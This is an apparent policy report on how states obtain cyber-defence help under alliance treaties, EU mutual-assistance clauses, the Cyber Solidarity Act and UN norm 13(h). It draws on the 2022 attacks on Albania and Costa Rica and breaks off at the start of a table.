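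A treaty is harder to drop, though not as hard as it should be. The Pacific treaties typically allow a party to leave with a year's notice. In 1986 the United States suspended its ANZUS obligations to New Zealand, which had refused to let nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered American warships into its ports. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and according to the Lieber Institute article, Washington never gave a legal basis for it. This is a worrying precedent for a state that gives up frontier AI, because New Zealand lost its guarantor for refusing to have anything to do with a particular technology. Such a state would want its guarantor to agree in writing that the refusal could not later become grounds for withdrawing protection, even if the guarantor wanted to base its own AI systems there.

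It could also ask the guarantor to repeat the promise at a fixed annual meeting, so that a failure to repeat it would at least be noticeable. South Korea's experience in 2026 suggests adding a deadline for holding the meeting.

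## What must European Union members do when one of them is attacked?

European Union members' promises to help each other are written into the EU treaties, whereas the United States extended its Pacific treaties to cyberattacks through joint statements, which a later government can stop repeating. Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union obliges members to help a member that suffers armed aggression. Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges them to help after a terrorist attack or a disaster. Both clauses took effect with the Lisbon Treaty in 2009. Of the 27 members, 23 also belong to NATO. For the other four, Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the EU clauses are the closest equivalent to NATO's Article 5.

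### Two ways to ask for help

Under Article 42(7), the other members owe the victim "aid and assistance by all the means in their power". The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, explained how this should work in *Strengthening EU mutual assistance in case of an armed aggression* (2022), a paper for national diplomats. According to the paper, the victim alone decides whether to invoke the clause, and it must clearly tell all the other members that it is doing so. It also specifies what help it needs. The others have some discretion over what they send, which may be military or civilian, but it should be "meaningful" and meet the victim's requirements.

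Article 222 involves the EU's institutions from the start and requires them to mobilise everything available to them, including any military resources that members provide. Fazio explains in *The EU's Mutual Defence Clause* that the Council of the EU, where the members' ministers meet, restricted the use of Article 222 in 2014. A government may invoke it only if it has tried the national and EU tools it already has and considers that the crisis "clearly overwhelms" them.

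| | Article 42(7) | Article 222 |
|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | Armed aggression on a member's territory | A terrorist attack, or a natural or man-made disaster |
| Who can invoke it | The victim | The victim, once the crisis overwhelms it |
| Who must help | The other members | The other members and the EU institutions |
| Who coordinates | The victim, which may ask EU bodies to do it | The members in the Council, with the EU institutions |
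| May members choose the form of help? | Yes, but it should meet the victim's needs | Yes |

Article 222 could suit the victim of a cyberattack well. A blackout that kills hospital patients looks like a man-made disaster whoever caused it, so the government might not have to prove that a foreign attacker had committed armed aggression. But it can invoke the article only once its own responders are overwhelmed, and by then a fast attacker may have done most of the damage.

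### The only use, by France in 2015

On 13 November 2015, Islamic State attackers killed 131 people in Paris, according to Fazio. Four days later, France's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, invoked Article 42(7) at an already scheduled meeting of EU ministers. His counterparts unanimously promised support, and the Council took no formal decision.

The drafters had meant Article 222 for terrorist attacks like those in Paris in 2015. According to Fazio, France preferred Article 42(7) because it involves only governments, does not need a unanimous Council decision, and has no set procedure.

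Le Drian asked for help abroad, particularly in Mali, the wider Sahel, Iraq and Syria. French officials then negotiated with each country separately. Ireland, for instance, assigned more people to the EU's training mission in Mali. Parapolitika, a Greek news outlet, reports that most members increased their contributions to existing missions within weeks. This freed French forces to return home or join the campaign against Islamic State.

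The clause worked for France, but that case is only a limited guide to how it would work after a cyberattack. France had large armed forces, knew what help it wanted, and asked for help that most members could provide in some form. A small country whose tax system had stopped working would need scarce specialists, and might not know for days which kind.

Members can also help one another without invoking the mutual defence clause, Article 42(7). In 2026, during the war with Iran, a drone hit RAF Akrotiri, a British air base in Cyprus. France came to the island's aid, according to Politis' *EU Puts Mutual Defence Clause to the Test*, though Cyprus did not invoke the clause.

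### How cyberattacks came under the clauses

EU leaders have never adopted an equivalent of NATO's Wales declaration. Fazio finds no European Council decision or conclusions on how to interpret Article 42(7), so the case for including cyberattacks rests on less authoritative documents. In 2012 the European Parliament resolved that the clause could cover cyberattacks on critical infrastructure if an outside attacker launched them to cause severe damage. Four years later the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief wrote that several serious hybrid threats, which combine methods such as sabotage, disinformation and hacking, could together constitute armed aggression.

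The 2022 EEAS paper says more directly that armed aggression can take the form of a cyberattack, and that the attacker need not be a state as long as the attack comes from abroad. Including non-state attackers is consistent with France's use of the clause against terrorists, but less consistent with France's published view of cyber law, which requires a state to be behind an armed attack.

The position on Article 222 is less explicit. A 2016 EU protocol on hybrid attacks mentions it but not Article 42(7). *A Legal Map of Cyberspace*, by Piernas López, Cervell Hortal and colleagues, lists both clauses among the EU's possible responses to a cyberattack. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, whom Fazio cites, argues that Article 222 also lets members help one another against sabotage too minor to count as an armed attack.

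Some authors think "armed aggression" is broader than NATO's "armed attack" and would therefore protect EU members against lesser attacks. Fazio disagrees. Both treaties refer to the same right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and the EU's wording may just be a literal translation of the French *agression armée*. If so, an EU member has to show the same severity of harm as a NATO ally, with the same uncertainty. Unlike a NATO ally, though, it can make the first judgment itself about whether an attack qualifies.

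The aggression must also be on the victim's territory. Fazio concludes that the clause does not apply to an attack on a member's ship in international waters, and that it is unclear whether it applies to attacks on satellites. As with the Japanese treaty, it is also unclear whether an attack on government records stored on foreign servers would count.

### What the exercises found

EU governments have practised for this several times. Ministers discussed hybrid scenarios in 2019, and in 2021 the ambassadors who sit on the EU's Political and Security Committee held three exercises on hybrid threats, cyberattacks and the relationship between the two clauses. A major cyber exercise for foreign ministers was due in early 2022, but Parapolitika reports that it never took place because the date coincided with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

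ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also runs regular exercises. Alatalu describes two series. One is for senior officials and in 2024 tested when they should escalate a crisis. The other includes companies from sectors such as healthcare and energy. These exercises test the cooperation members would need in a crisis whether or not anyone had invoked a clause.

In 2026 Cyprus, which held the EU's rotating presidency, pressed for a working procedure for Article 42(7). EU leaders asked the Commission in April to draft one, with no public deadline, according to Großwald's *EU Tasks Commission with Article 42.7 Blueprint at Nicosia Summit*. Seventeen years after the Lisbon Treaty came into force, the EEAS conceded in a new paper, as reported by Parapolitika, that "currently there is no common understanding" among members of how to invoke or carry out the article.

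Ambassadors held a first simulation in early May. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, described the planned scenarios in EEAS's *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)* (2026). In one, a NATO member is attacked and both the EU and NATO clauses apply. In another, the victim is outside NATO. In the third, a hybrid attack falls below the threshold of NATO's Article 5. Kallas said the exercise had exposed gaps, including uncertainty about who could ask the Commission for what, and called the EU article "very wide and vague".

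In September ministers backed a new protocol for hybrid threats but insisted that it complement NATO's work (Euronews, *EU hybrid response must work ‘hand in hand’ with NATO, ministers say*, 2026). A month-long crisis exercise, again with a hybrid scenario, was scheduled to end on 20 November (The Brussels Times, *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders*, 2026).

### Neutral members and national parliaments

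Ireland worried that a mutual defence clause would end its neutrality, so the drafters added a sentence protecting "the specific character" of certain members' security policies. The treaty does not name those members, but lawyers generally take them to be the four outside NATO. Sari thinks only these four may refuse military help when the situation calls for it, and that they would still have to offer another kind of help.

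This exception matters less for cyberattacks than for invasions, because Ireland could, for example, lend malware analysts to Austria without sending soldiers. Irish law makes military deployments slow, since sending forces abroad has required the approval of the government, the parliament and the UN Security Council. In 2026 the Irish government was trying to abolish this "triple lock", because it lets Russia or any other permanent member of the Security Council veto an Irish deployment. Opposition parties and more than 400 academics objected.

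Domestic law can also make it hard for a non-neutral member to help. In *Die Reichweite der europäischen Beistandspflicht*, von Rochow (2026) describes a hypothetical case, which he does not consider far-fetched, in which Germany owes a partner help but its parliament, the Bundestag, refuses to approve it. German law requires parliamentary consent for military operations, and the Federal Constitutional Court has never had to decide how that requirement applies once another member has invoked the EU clause.

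### Should one government be able to activate the clause?

Sven Biscop, a Belgian defence scholar, thinks the EU has made Article 42(7) too easy to use. In the Egmont Institute's *This Means War!*, he argues that activating it means all 27 members are at war, and that governments should not do so to obtain "a handful of cyber experts". He thinks using it for anything less than war would weaken its deterrent value, and recommends Article 222 for smaller emergencies.

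He also objects to the victim deciding alone. Members may disagree about how serious a hybrid attack was or who launched it, yet the victim's response affects all of them. He wants an explicit collective decision, as in NATO.

Biscop's first argument is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2015, when France activated the clause and Ireland responded by sending a few more military trainers to Mali without considering itself at war. A government can be obliged to help without having to fight. His worry about disputed evidence is more convincing, especially for cyberattacks, but if the EU had to decide collectively, any member could block the decision, as in the North Atlantic Council. Members could reduce the problem by letting the victim obtain repairs and specialists based on its own account of the attack, while requiring a joint decision before anyone retaliated.

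### Rapid response teams

The EU has two main sources of practical cyber help, and neither requires the victim to invoke a treaty clause. The older one is the Cyber Rapid Response Teams, which Lithuania leads under the EU's framework for joint defence projects. The participating countries contribute experts, who can assist other members, EU institutions and missions, and partner countries.

In February 2022 the EU announced that it was deploying a Lithuanian-led cyber team to Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion began within days, and there is little public evidence of what the team achieved. EU members have since sent cyber aid to Ukraine through other channels, including the Tallinn Mechanism, which coordinates donors. The Lithuanian-led team, like NATO's, is small and would struggle in a wider crisis.

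### The Cyber Solidarity Act

The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, is the EU's newer source of help. Lawmakers based it on the EU's powers over industrial policy and finance. It has separate arrangements for detecting attacks and for responding to them.

The European Cybersecurity Alert System links centres that watch for attacks, analyse the data with the help of AI, and share warnings. Three or more countries can set up a joint centre together, and the EU pays up to 75% of the cost. In 2025 Alatalu found that the Nordic and Baltic countries had agreed to set one up in Denmark, while some other members had no such plans.

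The Cybersecurity Emergency Mechanism pays for preparation, supports assistance between members, and includes the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private firms that can contain an attack and start the recovery. After a member notifies the Commission of an incident, the Commission can call in the firms, along with ENISA and the network of national response teams. Poireault (2026), in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, counts 47 firms, all of which had to pass a check on who owns or controls them.

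The EU's offer is more concrete than NATO's Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, which relies on volunteers, because the EU has chosen the firms in advance and set aside money to pay them. But the EU's digital programme for 2025 to 2027 allocates only €36 million, or about €12 million a year for 27 members and several partners. That might pay for a few serious clean-ups, but it would not last long if attackers hit many countries at once.

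Officials also told Alatalu in interviews that members do not always want to share sensitive information, and that small countries fear the demanding certification process favours large firms from richer ones. Officials could name capable local companies that had not yet applied.

States outside the EU can also use the Reserve if they take part in the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology, and their agreement with the EU covers access. Moldova joined the programme in 2024 and later signed an amendment that made access to the Reserve possible. The Council approved Ukraine's access in June 2026. Neither country had to join a military alliance, and neither has to show it has suffered an armed attack before requesting help.

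A restraining state outside any alliance could reasonably ask for an arrangement like this. It would join a service with a budget and named suppliers, which is easier to check than a general promise of solidarity. However, Moldova and Ukraine are candidates for EU membership, so the EU has political reasons to protect them that it might not have for a state in Africa or Southeast Asia.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a use of the Reserve in a real attack. Alatalu found no confirmed deployment under the Act by August 2025. Poireault, reporting on Ukraine's admission ten months later, describes what the Reserve offers but mentions no use of it. As with NATO's team, a victim may have kept a deployment secret.

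### Does the EU have the stronger words and NATO the stronger forces?

Palasciano (2026), in *EU to Test NATO-Style Defense Guarantees to Operate Without US*, makes the common comparison that the EU's clause is worded more strongly than NATO's Article 5 but the EU lacks comparable military capabilities. The leaders of France and Greece go further and call the clause "reinforced concrete".

The EU's mutual defence clause is worded more strongly than NATO's. EU members must help an attacked member "by all the means in their power", whereas a NATO ally must take only the action it "deems necessary". An attacked EU member can also invoke the clause without a vote. But Fazio concludes that members can choose what kind of help to give and how much, and that there is no disciplinary procedure against a member that does too little. Germany's constitutional court held in 2009 that the EU obligation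 does not go beyond NATO's. Under the clause, NATO remains "the foundation of their collective defence" for states that belong to both.

The second half of the comparison is right about a conventional war, because NATO has a command structure and detailed defence plans and the EU has nothing equivalent. But much of NATO's strength is American, and Fix and Fiott (2026), in *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, expect the United States to keep reducing its role in Europe. Their three models for replacing that role are a more European NATO, an EU defence union and a coalition of willing states, and they think some combination is most likely.

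The EU is better equipped than NATO, at least on paper, to help repair networks after a cyberattack. It has a funded reserve of private firms, while NATO has its team of six and its volunteers. Neither organisation has offensive cyber tools of its own. The EU can impose economic sanctions, which NATO cannot, but only if its members agree unanimously.

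## What do UN norms say about a state that asks for help?

Most countries belong to neither NATO nor the EU, and many have no defence treaty with a strong partner. If a cyberattack shuts down their power stations, these countries can still appeal to a recommendation that experts from 20 governments agreed on at the UN in June 2015. Under it, every state should respond when another needs help against a cyberattack on its critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as electricity, water and hospitals.

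### Eleven voluntary norms

The recommendation appears in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The United States, Russia and China all had experts in the group, and Estonia sent Marina Kaljurand, its former ambassador in Moscow. Paragraph 13 lists eleven norms of responsible behaviour. The norm on assistance is item (h), so diplomats call it norm 13(h).

Under norm 13(h), states "should respond to appropriate requests for assistance" from a state whose critical infrastructure is under cyberattack. If the attack is coming from their own territory, they should also respond to appropriate requests to mitigate it, with "due regard for sovereignty".

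The experts described all eleven norms as "voluntary, non-binding", so a government that ignores a call for help breaks no law. But they also wrote that norms reflect the international community's expectations and allow it to judge how states behave, so other states can still criticise that government. The General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus and called on all UN members to be guided by it, according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Background to UN discussions on responsible state behaviour*. Norm 13(h) therefore applies between all members, even enemies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* acknowledges that the norm "may seem banal", but the United States, Russia and China had all accepted it.

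Norm 13(f), in the same list, resembles a negative security assurance. Under it, a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure by cyberattack if doing so is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considers its operation lawful can go ahead.

### What makes a request appropriate?

The experts of 2015 did not define "appropriate", and neither does a later group's commentary on each norm, which the United Nations published in 2021. The fullest attempt at a definition is in Kastelic's *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure* (2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

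Under the norm, the victim has to ask for help, because other states are not expected to offer it unprompted. Kastelic thinks an appropriate request should describe the incident and specify what the other state should do. The help need not be technical. For example, a country whose power stations had stopped working could ask its neighbours for electricity.

Each state decides for itself what infrastructure is critical. A country that depends on tourism may list that sector as critical, while others would not. Kastelic advises governments to keep the list short, since they are supposed to protect everything on it. Other states would probably also take a government's requests for help less seriously if it called everything critical.

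The norm sets no minimum level of harm. According to the 2021 commentary, it is particularly important for attacks that could threaten international peace, but it also covers others. A government that had lost its tax and pension records could ask for help before anyone had settled whether it had suffered an armed attack.

The state asking for help would not have to name the attacker either. Kastelic argues that during the emergency, investigators should look for the culprit only as far as this helps limit the damage. They should keep any evidence they find, since the victim may want it later for a prosecution or a legal claim against a state. Putting damage control before attribution suits the victim much better than Article 5 does.

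### What the helper owes

Taken literally, the 2015 text only calls for a state to "respond" to a request for help, so a prompt refusal would satisfy it. Under the 2021 commentary, a state that receives a request should offer "any assistance they have the capacity and resources to provide", if that assistance is reasonably available and practicable. This is fairly close in scope to the EU's mutual defence clause, but only the EU clause is legally binding.

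The state receiving the request also judges its own capacity to help. It should do so openly and quickly. It may hire private firms to help, but nobody expects it to guarantee a result. If it replied that all its specialists were busy, the victim could not check whether this was true.

The commentary recommends common forms for requests and replies, which governments could draw up voluntarily. The state replying would acknowledge the request and, if it could help, specify how, when and on what terms. Even a refusal would be useful if it came within hours, because the victim could seek help elsewhere.

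Accepting help from an unfamiliar state carries risk. The 2021 experts, discussing a related norm, added that a helping state should not use the opportunity to attack the state it is helping or a third state. A small country might reasonably prefer slower help from a government it knows.

### Attacks from a state's own territory

The second half of norm 13(h) covers mitigation, which is narrower than assistance. Kastelic takes it to mean technical action against the attack itself. The state the attack is coming from should take reasonable measures to end it or to limit the spread of the malicious code.

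Norm 13(c) overlaps with this. It says that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. The 2021 commentary describes how this should work:

1. The victim notifies the state from which the attack is coming.
2. That state acknowledges the notice, which does not mean that it accepts what the notice says.
3. It takes reasonable steps, within its capacity, to investigate and end the activity.
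4. If it lacks the capacity, it may ask other states or private firms for help.

No government has to monitor everything on its networks, and an attack from its territory does not by itself make it responsible. These limits are fair, but they give a government that doesn't want to help several excuses.

Kastelic points out that norm 13(h) leaves out transit states, whose networks the attack only passes through. The 2021 commentary partly fills this gap by applying norm 13(c) to activity "transiting through" a state's territory. However, norm 13(c) covers only internationally wrongful acts, and a criminal gang's ransomware may not be one. The gap could matter because attackers often work through hijacked machines in many countries, as they did against Estonia.

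The mitigation part of the norm lets a victim make a request of a government that would never be its ally, which a defence pact cannot easily do. In 2007 Russia refused Estonia's formal request to help identify suspects on Russian territory. In 2015 a Russian expert joined the consensus that states should respond when asked to stop attacks coming from their territory. A victim can now cite that consensus to Russia, although Russia can reply that it is looking into the matter. The request is least likely to work when the host government ordered the attack, even though that government could most easily stop it.

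### Whom to call

A state that needs help must know whom to contact in another government. The 2015 experts proposed a directory of contact points, and states agreed in 2022 to create one. The UN launched it on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026). By July 2025 it covered more than 115 states (Digital Watch, *Opening of the session*, 2025). The UN has 193 members, so more than a third were probably still missing.

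UN officials test the directory every six months by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. In March 2025 the UN held the first exercises in which diplomatic and technical contacts practised using the directory.

Dominioni describes how cautiously states approached even this modest directory. Some worried about sovereignty, neutrality and misuse. Proposals to add a platform for sharing information in real time, or a way to settle disputes, met objections that they would expand the directory too far. Some states also did not want it used to pass political judgment on another state's conduct. Proposals for exercises had won little support on their own, but gained more once their sponsors presented them as a way to make the directory work.

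UN officials have written an optional template that governments can use for general communication between their contacts. States were still discussing it in July 2025. Ten years after the experts adopted norm 13(h), states still had no agreed worldwide form for requesting assistance.

The directory is useful for finding whom to contact, especially for a small country that has no embassy in the capital it needs to reach. But the official who receives the message will usually have to find someone else with the authority to send help, and the directory does not speed up the decision to send it.

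### The 2025 report and the new mechanism

From 2021 to 2025, a working group open to all UN members held these discussions. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which states adopted by consensus on 11 July 2025, restates norm 13(h) and repeats the 2021 advice on common forms, but does not strengthen the duty to help. Many of its recommendations are that states keep discussing the subject.

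The states recognised that AI models had "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious cyber activity, including through AI-generated malware. They proposed that developing countries should have ready access to tools for detecting and responding to attacks, and took note of proposals to make security products easier for all states to obtain. A restraining state would welcome both ideas, but no government has committed to supplying anything. A UN fund to help countries build up their defences was still under discussion.

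The report's main practical result was a permanent successor body, the Global Mechanism. Each year it will hold a week of plenary meetings and a week of thematic meetings. One thematic group deals with specific security challenges and the other with building countries' capacity. The first five-yearly review is due in 2030, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

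The Mechanism started slowly. At its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, states elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as the first chair. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia did not oppose her but complained about the procedure used to clear her candidacy in advance. Iran and Russia then asked for changes to the plenary agenda. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that the session ended without final agreement on the agenda or on who would help run the thematic groups. In April, Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that relying on consensus could paralyse the Mechanism if states took consensus to require unanimity.

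The first plenary took place from 20 to 24 July. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia called for legally binding agreements and a better contact directory. The EU wanted states to start using the confidence-building measures they had already agreed on, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. A binding treaty could make norm 13(h) a legal duty if its drafters included it, but negotiations would probably take years. The EU's approach could improve the handling of requests sooner. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

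The Mechanism meets for two weeks a year. It can use that time to work on forms, exercises and the directory, but it is not designed to organise help for a government during an attack.

### Has the norm brought anyone help?

Compliance with norm 13(h) is hard to measure because governments do not have to report the requests they receive or how they answer them. A state whose request was refused might also keep quiet in the hope that a later one will be accepted. When a state does send help, it may have several reasons for doing so.

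In November 2022 a cyberattack cut off the government of Vanuatu, a small Pacific island state, from its email, websites and online services. Officials worked with pen and paper or private email accounts, the government paid its employees late, and courts lost records. Australian experts began helping within about a week and later helped rebuild the network. By the end of the month Vanuatu had restored 70% of its servers.

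*The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response* (Lostri and Wood, 2023) attributes this help to Vanuatu's existing partnership with Australia. It finds the same pattern in Costa Rica that year, where an agreement with Spain was particularly useful. It cites the 2021 UN report on the general value of cooperation but does not mention norm 13(h). This is weak evidence that the norm played no part, since officials could have had it in mind without saying so.

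Australia would very probably have helped Vanuatu even without the UN norm. The two governments had already worked together on cyber security, and Australia has a strong interest in the stability of its Pacific neighbours. Shortly after the attack, they signed a security agreement that covers joint responses to significant cyber incidents, which suggests that they saw value in a firmer commitment than a UN recommendation.

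A request to a country with no ties to the victim would be a better test of the norm. An official there who wanted to help could point to a standard that the whole General Assembly had endorsed, which might persuade a reluctant minister to lend a few analysts. It is unlikely to persuade a government that sees a serious risk in helping, such as offending the attacker.

### What a defence pact adds

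Norm 13(h) covers more states than any other promise of cyber help, and few such promises are easier to invoke. Any UN member can ask for help under it without having to show that it has suffered an armed attack or identify who was responsible. It can ask many governments at once, and none of them can veto help from another.

States accepted these generous terms because the norm commits them to little. A government that ignores a request under norm 13(h) risks only some embarrassment, and only if the victim makes the refusal public, whereas a NATO member that abandoned an ally would break a treaty and weaken an alliance its own safety depends on. The norm also does not require any state to keep specialists or money ready for others.

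The norm's wording does not depend on the attacker's tools, so whatever protection it provides extends to AI-enabled attacks. But states that forgo frontier AI get no more protection than states that continue to develop it. The Security Council's 1995 nuclear assurance, by contrast, was given specifically to states that had renounced nuclear weapons. To give states a reason to forgo frontier AI, a guarantor would have to offer something that other UN members do not get. It could keep the norm's low threshold for assistance and add a deadline for replying to requests and a minimum amount of help.

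## Who helped Albania and Costa Rica in 2022?

In 2022 attackers crippled the online government services of two small countries, Costa Rica and Albania, within three months of each other. Albania had belonged to NATO since 2009. Costa Rica had abolished its army in 1948 and had no comparable alliance, although it is a party to the Rio Treaty among states of the Americas. Foreign governments and companies helped both countries, and neither had to invoke a mutual defence clause.

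### Fourteen months inside Albania's networks

Albania provides about 95% of its government services online. It also shelters some 3,000 people associated with the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled opposition group that Iran considers terrorist, according to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*.

The intruders entered a government network around May 2021 through an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that had been public since 2019. FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), an advisory by two US agencies, describes what they did next. For about a year they returned periodically to copy email. In May and June 2022 they stole passwords and explored the wider network. On 15 July they began encrypting files as a ransomware gang would, and when Albanian defenders responded, they switched to a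 wiper.

The government took its main online portal down and did not fully restore it until 12 August. Rama (2022), in *Video Message of Prime Minister Edi Rama*, nevertheless called the damage "minimal" compared with the attackers' goals, and said the attackers had not irreversibly wiped any data. Microsoft (2022), whose response team Albania had hired, put the total impact at under 10% of the government's systems. The White House, however, said the attack had "destroyed government data". These accounts are compatible if technicians restored the wiped files from copies.

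### The evidence against Iran

Microsoft published unusually detailed evidence linking the attack on Albania to Iran. Its investigators had observed attackers working from Iran. The wiper used the same licence key as a wiper that Iranian state hackers had used against a Middle Eastern energy company in 2019. The ransomware was signed with a digital certificate that Microsoft found on only 15 other files, some of them linked to Iran.

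Iran also had a motive. The attack came a week before a planned MEK conference in Albania, and the attackers' messages closely imitated those in recent cyberattacks on Iran, which Tehran blamed on the MEK and Israel. Microsoft thinks this imitation makes it less likely that another country was posing as Iran, but this is the weakest part of the case because a careful impostor would copy such details too. The technical evidence is harder to fake, and the FBI also found that Iranian state hackers were responsible. Iran denied involvement.

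Albania could prove far more about who attacked it than Estonia could in 2007, but it still took 54 days to accuse Iran publicly. Its portal had been back online for almost four weeks by then, so any help that depended on attribution would have come too late to restore it.

### What Albania and its allies did about Iran

On 7 September Rama cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Daily Sabah called this the first known case of a country cutting ties over a cyberattack.

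Albania also considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. Rama did not mention the article in his message of 7 September, and much of what he said would have weakened an appeal to it. He spoke of "State-sponsored aggression", but also said that the attack had failed and every system was working again. In a letter to the UN, Albania accused Iran of breaching norms of "peacetime" behaviour, which is not how a country would normally describe an armed attack.

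In NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council concerning the malicious cyber activities* (2022), issued on 8 September, the allies condemned the attack and acknowledged "the statements by Albania and other Allies" that blamed Iran. The CCDCOE summary describes this as NATO attributing the attack to Iran, but the allies did not jointly make that attribution. They said they would support each other against cyber threats, "including by considering possible collective responses", but did not name any.

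On 21 September, a NATO delegation led by James Appathurai, a deputy assistant secretary general, visited Tirana. According to SecurityWeek's *NATO's Team in Albania to Help on Iran-Alleged Cyberattack*, he offered "political and practical support" and help coordinating other members' assistance. NATO also said that its own and allied experts were supporting their Albanian counterparts, but did not specify how many there were or what they were doing.

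The United States acted against Iran more directly. On 9 September it imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister, freezing any property under US jurisdiction and barring Americans from dealing with them. But USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Intelligence Ministry* (2022) points out that the ministry was already under US sanctions over terrorism and human rights abuses. The new measures therefore probably had little further effect on it.

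### The second attack

That same evening, two days after Rama's announcement, Albanian officials discovered another attack, on police systems, and shut down the database that records everyone entering and leaving the country. Travellers queued at the borders while some officers registered them by hand. The system was working again by Monday 12 September, according to Tirana Times' *Albania says it has repelled renewed Iranian cyber attack* (2022).

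The hackers, who called themselves Homeland Justice, then published stolen police and intelligence files for two months. *Iran's Balkan front* (Zaimi, 2022) reports that one batch contained the names and contact details of 600 intelligence officers. That leak may have done more lasting harm than the border queues, and no response team could undo it.

Albania's break with Iran and the allies' condemnation did not stop the attackers, and may have provoked them. The FBI and CISA note that the second wave closely followed the public accusation and the break in relations, but this timing does not prove that the attackers would otherwise have stopped. The second wave is also a poor test of the American sanctions, because Washington announced them only that day.

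The second attack came eight weeks after the first, when foreign specialists were already helping, yet the attackers could still reach an important police system using similar tools. They may have kept an old way in or found a new one. Either way, Albania would have been safer if it had searched its networks thoroughly before it expelled the diplomats.

Homeland Justice has since claimed further attacks in Albania, on Tirana's city government in June 2025 and on parliament in March 2026. The intruders in parliament's systems deleted data from some staff accounts, but the main systems kept working, according to Tirana Times' *Albanian Parliament Under Cyberattack Linked to Iran* (2026).

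### How a hunt-forward operation works

After the September attack the United States sent Albania a team from the Cyber National Mission Force, a unit of US Cyber Command. U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) explains how these hunt-forward operations work:

1. The partner government invites the team, chooses which networks it may search and gives it access.
2. American and local specialists sit side by side and look for intruders that the existing defences have missed.
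3. The team gives its findings to the host, which has to remove the intruders and repair the weaknesses itself.
4. If the host agrees, the team takes what it has learned back to the United States, so that American agencies and companies can prepare for the same methods.

The last step gives the United States its own reason to offer these missions, though the host has to reveal its own weaknesses to a foreign military.

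The Albanian mission involved two dozen people and lasted three months, according to The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania*. The head of Albania's state IT agency said it "made us feel safe", but Albania received the help, so this is not an independent assessment. A spokesperson for the unit would not say how many networks the team had searched or what kind they were, so outsiders cannot judge what the mission achieved.

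A hunt is most useful before an attack, while intruders are still preparing. A team that had searched Albania's networks in 2021 might have found the intruders copying email. By March 2023 the unit had deployed 44 times to 22 countries, including Ukraine, which is not in NATO.

### Costa Rica's lost tax and health systems

Conti, a ransomware gang thought to be based in Russia, got into Costa Rica's systems on 11 April 2022. The finance ministry struggled with the attack for days without telling the technology ministry, which led the national response. That ministry found out on 17 April from a post by Conti on the dark web. Jorge Mora Flores, then the ministry's director of digital governance, told Lostri and Wood that weak rules on reporting incidents had made the damage last longer. Agencies that might have prepared became easier targets. The attackers eventually hit 27 public bodies,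 nine of them severely.

Conti demanded a ransom for not publishing stolen files, including citizens' tax returns. Lostri and Wood put the demand at $10 million and CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* puts it at $20 million, probably because the gang raised it. The government refused to pay. It had to shut down the computers that handled tax declarations, imports and exports, and thousands of teachers went unpaid. The country's chamber of foreign trade estimated losses of $125 million in the first 48 hours, while other estimates start at $38 million a day. The chamber published its figure while the attack was still unfolding, so it is only rough.

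A new president, Rodrigo Chaves, took office on 8 May and immediately declared a national emergency, which released funds. Officials thought the worst was over. On 31 May Hive, a gang that shared some members with Conti, used previously stolen passwords to attack the Social Security Fund, which runs public healthcare. The fund took its systems offline, and medical staff lost access to patients' records. According to local reports, the attack damaged about half of the fund's 1,500 servers. Mora Flores thinks the change of government gave the criminals an opportunity because the new administration did not keep the response teams together.

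By June 2022 the government had spent more than $24 million on its response, most of it at the Social Security Fund. Eight months after the incident, it had not fully restored its systems.

Costa Rica's technology ministry had contacted Spain, the United States and Israel as one of its first steps in April. Any UN member can request such help under norm 13(h), but the ministry turned to governments with which Costa Rica already had ties. Under an existing agreement, Spain donated 100,000 licences for a tool that blocks ransomware and sent a technical team. Israel, which had signed a memorandum on cyber security with Costa Rica, supplied intelligence. Microsoft and Cisco, also existing partners, provided free tools.

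The United States sent experts. On 6 May it also offered up to $10 million for information identifying or locating the leaders of the Conti gang, and up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of anyone involved in a Conti attack. This money was for informants and would not fund repairs to Costa Rica's computers. Conti collapsed that year, but CyberScoop's *White House announces $25 million in cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica* attributes this to the gang's public support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which split its members and led to a huge leak of its messages.

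### Who sent what, and when

The largest grants came long after the emergencies. The United States announced $25 million for Albania in February 2023 and the same amount for Costa Rica in March, after Chaves asked President Biden directly. Costa Rica's grant was to pay for a central security operations centre, training, equipment and software, according to The Record's *US commits $25 million to Costa Rica for Conti ransomware recovery*. A White House official told reporters that the FBI's main incident response team had helped both countries before the grants.

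| Victim | Helper | How soon | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
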